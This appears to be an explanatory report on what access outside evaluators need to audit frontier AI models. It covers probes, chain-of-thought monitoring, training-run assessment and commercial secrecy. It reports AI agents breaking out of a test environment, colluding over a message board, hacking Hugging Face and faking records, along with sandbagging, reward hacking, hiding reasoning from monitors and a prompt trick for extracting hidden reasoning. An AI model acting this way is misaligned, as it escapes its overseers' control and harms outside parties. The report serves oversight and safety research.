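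Access mattered most in the manipulation audit, in which a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to have the opposite prediction and similar confidence. An auditor who saw only the predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, seeing the logit added 0.08 to the score, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains information about the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the auditor could see more than the prediction.

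The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues also tested a less careful developer, who swapped in the most similar input that had the opposite prediction and ignored the level of confidence. An auditor could then detect the swap almost perfectly from the logit alone. In both versions, the developer passed on genuine internal values from the wrong input. A developer who invented those values might be harder to catch, though an auditor who could run the model directly would not have to trust the developer's values.

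For the lie audit, Goyal and colleagues used existing conversations in which a user asked whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", was true. The model also received a separate instruction, withheld from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The table gives the average scores for the largest probes.

| Model | Reply text, 3,000 conversations | With token probabilities, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 100 | With one hidden layer, 3,000 | With all six depths, 3,000 |
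|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

These scores show when an auditor can replace access with data. Goyal and colleagues describe the trade with level curves, which join combinations of resources that give the same score, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. If P is the best score that an auditor can get from a given amount of access, data and computing power, each level curve is the set of combinations for which

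P(access, data, computing power) = c

for some fixed score c. On Gemma, 3,000 conversations with token probabilities scored 0.932, and 100 conversations with one hidden layer scored 0.930. The two combinations lie on almost the same level curve, so an auditor without activations could make up for it with 30 times as many conversations. On Mistral, ten times as many were enough, since 1,000 conversations with token probabilities scored 0.856, slightly above the 0.849 for 100 with a hidden layer.

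On Qwen, collecting more conversations did not make up for the lack of internal access. With access to one hidden layer, the auditor scored 0.983 from 100 conversations, but with token probabilities the score was only 0.884 from 3,000. Going from 1,800 to 3,000 conversations had raised that second score by just 0.018, so a few thousand more of the same kind probably would not have closed the gap. More varied conversations might have helped, because the 3,000 already included every statement available for training.

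A company could give an auditor most of the benefit of activations on this task by supplying them from one layer, without sharing its weights. With 3,000 conversations, the average score across the four models was 0.904 with token probabilities, 0.981 with the hidden layer nearest the output and 0.993 with all six depths. The score for Mistral, however, continued to improve with deeper layers. A larger probe added at most 0.035.

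Access to internals therefore helped most where the outputs revealed least. Outputs fully determine a fairness gap, while the manipulation was designed to leave no trace in the prediction. Lies fell in between, and how much the outputs revealed about them depended on the model. From the reply text alone, auditors did well on Gemma but much less well on Mistral.

### Lies that the probe has not seen before

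A probe that scores 0.99 on one kind of lie may fail on another. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes they had trained on lies told under instruction, without retraining them, on three other kinds. In the first, a user with a stated harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about weapons or hacking, and the model falsely denies it. In the second, a user who also states a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different letter from its usual answer. In the third, the model claims a character trait opposite to the one it normally claims.

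With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Access still helped with some of these lies. For claims about character, going from the reply text to all six depths raised the score from 0.725 to 0.806 on Llama and from 0.654 to 0.793 on Gemma. For false denials of knowledge, the same change raised it from 0.628 to 0.870 on Qwen, but only from 0.539 to 0.559 on Llama.

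The high score on Qwen is also less impressive than it looks, because it fell to 0.624 when Goyal and colleagues counted only replies in which the model denied knowing the answer, truthfully or not. The probe had probably relied partly on the difference between replies such as "Yes" and "I don't know".

For the multiple-choice lies, deeper access sometimes made the probe worse. On Llama, it scored 0.570 with token probabilities and 0.492 with all six depths, which is no better than guessing. On Mistral, the score fell from 0.558 to 0.471. Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 conversations lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes that used hidden layers.

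Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to the lies in their training data. The instruction to deceive may have left traces in the activations even though the probes never received its text. If so, the probes were partly detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. A probe trained on such lies could then miss a model that lied without being told to.

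This is a serious problem for auditors because they can easily instruct a model to lie but have few confirmed examples of a model lying on its own initiative. Without those examples, they can't train a probe on the lies they care about or check that it works. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box probes for deception did only slightly better than black-box ones.

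### How well test models represent frontier models

The small classifiers in the first two audits took five numbers as input and gave a yes or no answer. The fairness result should also apply to many larger systems, because it follows from how the gap is defined. The manipulation result is less likely to apply to them. A yes or no contains almost no information about the question, but an evaluator would usually notice if a chatbot wrote a paragraph answering a different question. A closer equivalent for chatbots would be a company secretly sending evaluators' questions to a safer model than the one its customers use, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

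The experiments on language models are closer to real audits, but their results are less independent than they appear because Taylor and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues all relied at least partly on Llama 3.3 70B. Goyal and colleagues found large differences among just four models, and they say it is unclear how their results would change for large-scale models and other kinds of audit.

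Planted faults may also differ from those that arise during normal training. Fine-tuning a model to have one narrow fault changes a small part of its internal values, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the fault easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it, and reading their chains of thought could not have exposed them. If a frontier model sandbagged strategically, its plan might appear in its chain of thought, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist the tester's attempts to restore its performance.

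Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Following this recommendation for a frontier model would require measuring how much each kind of access adds. But their method needs someone who has every level of access and knows the correct answers, so that they can see what an auditor with less access would miss. For a closed model, only the developer, or an evaluator with the same access, could make that measurement.

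## Why would evaluators need reasoning traces, training records and internal systems?

Even a model's complete weights contain no record of how the company trained it or what the model has done since. Engineers may have noticed problematic behavior halfway through training and masked it. The company may have used copies of the model internally for months before release, and some may have misbehaved. An evaluator can learn about these things only from the company's records.

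### Faults that training can hide

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* argued against testing only the final checkpoint. Apollo is mainly concerned with models that scheme consistently in pursuit of a stable goal. Such a model would escape detection in the final checkpoint only if it both avoided blatant misbehavior whenever its developers could catch it and had reasoning so hard to follow that nobody could tell from it what the model would do in other circumstances.

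Training can push a model towards meeting both conditions. Early in reinforcement learning, a model might write in its chain of thought that it is giving answers the grader will reward so that it can keep some other goal. Later training might stop the model from writing this without removing the goal. An evaluator who could question checkpoints from the whole run might find one that still writes about the goal.

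Checkpoints show roughly when a habit appeared, but not why. To find out why, Apollo wants to inspect the training data, environments and rollouts. A model that fakes good behaviour in an artificial test is more concerning if it also did so in real training, because training would then have rewarded it for faking, perhaps many times. The remedy also depends on the cause. A company can delete one bad dataset fairly easily, but it can't easily remove a slight pressure towards cheating that runs through hundreds of environments. Apollo worries that teams in a hurry to release a model will prefer the diagnosis with the easier fix.

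Apollo would also review the decisions that engineers made during training. Suppose a model starts to cheat so often that it stops learning. The engineers could repair the faulty grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began, or they could continue training and add examples of honest work to overwrite the habit. Both might produce a model that passes the final tests, but the added examples might only have taught it to cheat less visibly. If engineers repeatedly keep whichever changes make the warning signs disappear, they are in effect selecting for models that don't show them.

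Apollo acknowledges a large gap in this argument. Nobody has yet seen a model of this kind arise in ordinary development, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly, even with perfect access. Apollo is also very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. It intends to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies accepting the argument. But it makes a good case that assessments during training cause less delay, because evaluators can examine a training run while it continues, whereas tests of a finished model delay the release.

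Some dangers also arise in models that a company never releases. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to cause the July breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Pre-launch tests of OpenAI's products would not have covered it. The danger also depended on OpenAI's procedures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The same model would have been less dangerous if OpenAI had acted on those signs.

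An evaluator therefore has to assess the company's monitoring as well as the model. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo is to check at OpenAI. Two are that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo can't check the first claim without the records of that use.

### What a chain of thought shows

If a model scores low on a test, its chain of thought may show whether it is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, this helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and it exposed many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which made it more confident that the results were not misleading. For example, if OpenAI had trained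 GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, the absence of such thoughts would have been only weak evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

Reasoning traces can also show that a model behaved well for the wrong reason. OpenAI published extracts in which a model, deciding what to tell a board about a survey, reasoned about how to "maximize final reward" and wrote that it cared only about its grade. A model that is honest because it expects to be graded may become dishonest when it doesn't. But the extracts are hard to interpret. In one case the model mentioned both an evaluation and a training environment, so OpenAI could not say whether it thought it was being tested or trained.

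Chains of thought are informative partly because an ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it produces the next token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard problems some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. The model may solve easy problems without relying on the text, in which case what it writes may not reflect how it reached the answer.

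A model could also manipulate its chain of thought to mislead a monitor. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested whether models can control their reasoning by giving them restrictions, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, from March 2026, reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models under 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", used it four more times after noticing that it had already used it.

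These results are encouraging, but the models were following an artificial instruction rather than concealing a plan of their own, and companies have since released much stronger models. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers later compared the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. In some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors, so the researchers treat such control as an indirect sign of risk.

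### Reasoning without text

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers attributed the loss of visible reasoning partly to the models' architecture, to training methods and to efforts to save computing power. Recurrent depth is a design that shows how architecture could have this effect. Instead of sending each token through its layers once, a recurrent-depth model sends the activations through the same block of layers many times:

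h_(k+1) = F(h_k, x)

Here x is the input, h_k is the set of activations after k passes, and F is the block of layers. After the last pass, the model picks a token as usual.

Suppose an ordinary model has 60 layers. A calculation that needs 300 layers in sequence would take at least five tokens, which a monitor could read. A recurrent model could run a 10-layer block 30 times and finish the same calculation before producing any text. If the model were planning to deceive someone, the plan might exist only in its activations. Evaluators would then depend on probes and similar tools, which gave mixed results in the experiments on lying and planted faults.

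Companies normally choose an architecture for its performance and cost, and keep it secret from competitors. The choice also determines how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

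To assess this risk, an evaluator would need to know how much sequential computation the model can do between one token and the next, and whether it carries its reasoning forward in any form other than text. A company could answer both questions without describing the rest of the model's design. METR's terms at Anthropic exclude model architecture, so METR would get even these answers only if Anthropic chose to provide them.

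### What OpenAI's perplexity figures measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements that AI companies usually keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use it to set shared limits on development, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average loss per token:

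L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(t_i | earlier tokens)

and the perplexity itself is e^L. A model that always hesitated between ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's figures come from parts of its own internal code that it kept out of training. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
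|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown new abilities |

The figures suggest that small improvements in prediction can accompany large changes in ability, but they do not show which abilities will come next. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki said that it had not been obvious in advance what would appear at each level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities it expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

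Perplexity also leaves out most of what happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mainly because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of this improvement. The figures then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, which Mowshowitz takes as evidence that progress is accelerating. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data.

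Comparisons between companies are harder still, because models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still need the same test text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Companies can therefore compare models when they use the same data, although a test made of OpenAI's own code may favour OpenAI's models.

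Pachocki wants companies to stop at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. To enforce such a limit, an outsider would need training records to check that a company had measured the right checkpoint and that the test text had not leaked into the training data, since a model scores well on text it has memorised. Even a correct score would only help to estimate how capable the model was. It would not show whether the model schemed or whether the company could catch it.

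### METR's review of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. METR used its access to internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR divided the risk from AI agents into means, motive and opportunity, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. It could assess means, the harmful things an agent was able to do, by testing the models. Chains of thought and records of past misconduct gave some evidence of motive. Opportunity depended partly on the companies' defences, which an outsider can't test by sending questions to a model.

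METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. It also documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without access to unreleased models and information about how they were used, METR could at most have guessed at this from how the companies' products behaved.

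The conclusion is worded cautiously. "Plausibly" does not mean that METR found a rogue deployment, and a minimal one might be easy to shut down. Readers also can't fully check the evidence behind the conclusion, because each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no editorial control over the rest of what METR published.

METR has since listed the questions about internal development on which it thinks the public needs more evidence, including whether training suppresses signs of worse misalignment and whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm. The review had evidently not settled these questions, and it covered only February and March. The activity that led up to the Hugging Face breach began later, in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR carried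 out a second exercise from August to October.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them exchanged messages through a shared internal system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then allowed an outside team to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They published their results on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

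The team spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits. It had agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and later investigation worked.

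For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a poor sample for measuring how many agents had joined the attack, because it over-represented those that had. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

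The larger set let the team check its own evidence. The team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this it estimated that the agents in its records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that its records covered slightly more than 90% of all agents' activity on the board. The larger set also showed that a recurring label in the messages, which the team had taken for a phase of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

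| What the team concluded | Internal records it needed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts | How much they communicated elsewhere, though probably only a little |
| They attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked | Raw chains of thought | How training led to this behaviour |
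| About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts from both models | What the unreleased model would do in other circumstances |
| About 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale faked records | Transcripts and chains of thought | Whether more skilful tampering escaped notice |
| Impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Chains of thought and details of the test | Whether similar tasks in training had taught them to cheat |

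The chains of thought added most to the explanation of the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They did not submit them because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Their actions alone would have suggested that they broke in to steal the test's solutions, which is what The Decoder reported after OpenAI's first account of the breach.

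The team could not query the unreleased model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. With access, investigators could have rerun the situation with only solvable tasks, or with a clearer instruction not to touch outside systems, and measured how often the agents still misbehaved. Without access, they could describe what the agents had done but not test which circumstances led to the misbehavior.

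Excluding training limited the inquiry even more. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they so readily took orders from each other, but looking into this was out of scope. So although the team could trace part of the problem to ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way, it couldn't trace any of it to OpenAI's own training.

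The team also could not explain OpenAI's decisions before the attack. On 26 June, agents had gained full control of the internal system that they later used to message each other. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were messaging each other again. The team took much of this from OpenAI's statements and saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

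Even the right records were difficult to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, made errors that the team took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The team saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect other agents but was not confident that they would have noticed such lies.

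OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so it paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR said that, except where the report notes a redaction, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. But METR acknowledged that, while drafting, it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls.

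Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about how much these terms matter. One argued against calling the inquiry independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the team again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. The criticism is strongest on the choice of questions. The team gave detailed evidence of what the agents did and stated its caveats, but it had agreed in advance not to ask why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would behave this way.

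The public still learned more than it would have from OpenAI alone. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. METR's later assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run should give METR some of the training evidence that this inquiry lacked.

### How much detail a warning needs: a hypothetical example

Other companies could learn from such failures if they knew enough about how training caused them. Suppose Company A trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, and faulty tests make 300 of them impossible to solve honestly. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A model that solves the other 700 tasks and never cheats earns an average reward of 0.7. A model that also cheats to pass the 300 faulty tests earns an average of 1.0.

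Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at an impossible task and cheats in one of them by rewriting the tests. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.1. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, which is 0.9 for the cheating attempt and −0.1 for each honest one. Training therefore makes the cheating more likely and the honest attempts less likely. If no attempt cheats, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

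If Company A discovered that one of its programming environments rewarded cheating, it could warn Company B, but that fact alone would hardly tell B where to look. A more useful warning would explain that some of the tests were impossible to pass without cheating, that the model learned to rewrite them, and that it later tampered with records in unrelated work. B could then, without A's weights, code or tasks, search its own training records for tasks on which honest attempts always fail but a few attempts get full marks.

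B would also want to know how often A's model cheated before training began to reward cheating. If the chance p is 1% per attempt, the formula for rare faults, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives about a 10% chance of at least one cheating attempt in a group of ten and 63% in a group of 100. A can disclose p and keep its group size secret, because B can use its own in the formula.

A would have to explain the repair in more detail, describing what it changed, whether it trained on the chain of thought, and how it tested later checkpoints. If A says only that the cheating stopped, B can't tell whether A removed the impossible tasks and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, or trained the model on examples of innocent-looking reasoning. B might then copy a method that hides cheating instead of preventing it.

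If A bought the tasks from an outside supplier, the supplier's name might be the most useful detail to share, because B could check almost immediately whether it had bought them too. But Apollo Research counts the sources of reinforcement-learning data among the hardest secrets to contain, because someone can pass them on in a sentence and the recipient can't unlearn them. A might prefer to tell the supplier about the faulty tests and have it notify all its customers, so that B could get the warning without learning that A was one of them.

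## What do companies keep secret for commercial reasons?

Most of what AI companies withhold, such as the names of training-data suppliers, could help a competitor as much as a safety team. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used to train it, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. Anthropic gave similar reasons in November 2026, after it had redacted most of the key evidence from METR's review of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

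### What a rival could do with each secret

Developers test new ideas on small models before they risk money on a large one, and many of the ideas fail. The results of these tests make up much of what developers keep secret. Suppose a developer tests 40 changes to its training method at $500,000 each, and four of them work. A rival that learns which four worked can skip $18 million of failed experiments and the months they took. If the four changes together cut the computing needed for a given result by 30%, the rival also saves $90 million on a $300 million training run.

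| What companies withhold | How a rival would gain |
|---|---|
| Architecture | It could skip its own trials of size and layout, and copy choices that make a model cheaper to run |
| Data mix | It could copy the proportions of code, web pages and other text, and the rules for discarding bad material |
| Training methods | It could reach the same result with less computing power |
| Computing power spent on each stage | It would see which stage of training still repays more spending |
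| Reinforcement-learning environments | It could train its own models on them directly |
| Raw reasoning | It could train a model to imitate the reasoning |
| Results of unreleased models | It would learn which approaches are working, and could time its own launches accordingly |

A rival needs the environments and raw reasoning in bulk to make much use of them, but a single sentence can give away other secrets, like a supplier's name. If a developer disclosed that it had raised reinforcement learning from a tenth of its training budget to half, rivals would infer that the method kept improving models at that scale, without risking their own money to find out.

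Besides competition, companies have a legal reason to keep their training data secret. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that names its sources may attract similar lawsuits, so it has a reason to hide them even from people who aren't competitors.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover how each builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

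IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies' habits changed, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also credits disclosures without checking all of them against internal records. Still, IBM's score shows that a company can publish far more than its competitors and stay in business. IBM mostly sells smaller models to other businesses and publishes their weights, so it has less to lose from disclosure than a company whose main asset is a lead in capability.

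### Why trade-secret law discourages disclosure

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for about 20 years in return for describing it publicly. By contrast, US law protects a trade secret only while it has value because others don't know it, and only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that owners lose their property right if they disclose a secret to people who have no duty to protect it.

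A company's lawyers have reason to be cautious about disclosure, because the company can publish a withheld fact later but can't make a published one secret again. They also don't always know in advance which facts will prove valuable. If staff discuss training methods freely, a court may later doubt that the company took reasonable measures to keep them secret. It is therefore safer to treat everything about training as confidential, including details that would mainly interest a safety researcher.

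Trade secret protection can also cover failures. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state laws, says protected information can include the results of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work. A record of how a set of training environments led a model to learn to cheat could qualify, since it would save a rival from repeating the mistake. A safety warning to another developer would need to include the same information to be useful.

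An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement has a duty to protect the secret, so a company can show the evaluator internal records without giving up its trade-secret rights. Trade-secret law therefore discourages companies from publishing those records much more than from sharing them with evaluators.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Raw reasoning is valuable to rivals because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Its penalty for each token is

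−Σ_j q_j ln p_j

where q_j is the teacher's probability for token j and p_j is the student's. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the student learns that the second was a reasonable alternative and the third a poor one. A rival who sees only text gets less from each token, because it learns which token the teacher picked and nothing about the others. But it can collect a great deal of text.

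A model's text is more useful for training a student model if it includes reasoning. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which the student learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. A 3,000-token chain of thought gives the student 3,000 tokens to predict, which together set out a method.

In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that copying a stronger model's reasoning worked better for a smaller model than having it discover its own. Qwen 32B, a smaller open-weight model, scored 47.0% on problems from a US mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's stronger R1 model.

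A rival may need far fewer examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned another 32B model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning from a Gemini model that showed its thoughts to users at the time. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and made the 32B model competitive with an early OpenAI reasoning model on mathematics. It already had much of the necessary knowledge from pre-training, and the examples mainly taught it to use what it knew.

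In September 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and the wish to monitor the reasoning. To keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, OpenAI did not train o1 to make it polite or compliant, and it did not want customers to see the unfiltered text.

That is a good argument against showing raw reasoning to every customer, but not against showing it to an evaluator, who wants the unpolished version. OpenAI later acted on this distinction when it gave METR raw chains of thought for the 2026 review of four companies.

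By 2026 the companies were accusing others of large-scale distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. OpenAI told US lawmakers that people at DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions.

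Outsiders can't easily check these accusations because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It said it had linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. Anthropic also had a commercial and political interest in making the accusations, since it supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Anthropic said it had built detectors for suspicious patterns of use, including attempts to draw out reasoning, and had tightened its checks on the account types the campaigns exploited most. It said it was also sharing technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. Hiding the reasoning had evidently not been enough, because according to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts got a substitute for the hidden text by asking Claude to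 imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

These defences could also affect safety researchers, because sending thousands of prompts about a model's reasoning looks much like an attempt to distil the model. Companies can reduce this problem by registering known evaluators, but an independent researcher with an ordinary account may lose access.

Distillation does not explain every restriction on reasoning text. Sato wrote on LessWrong that METR had left some longer extracts out of its public evaluation of GPT-5, and that this had not affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI later allowed only 30 quotations in the public report on the Hugging Face breach. Nobody could distil a frontier model from 30 quotations, when even the s1 experiment used 1,000 complete examples. A company needs another reason to withhold short extracts, such as that they may reveal how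 it sets up its training tasks.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The clearest case of commercial secrecy conflicting with a safety question is METR's study of whether Claude is speeding up the development of its successors. If AI systems greatly accelerate AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Almost all the evidence is in records that would be valuable to competitors.

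METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The project was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic agreed to in September.

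Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount the agents spent on them
- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and computing
- measures of training compute in many areas
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances
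- the amount of code staff produced and the amount spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys, analyses and forecasts for a future model
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

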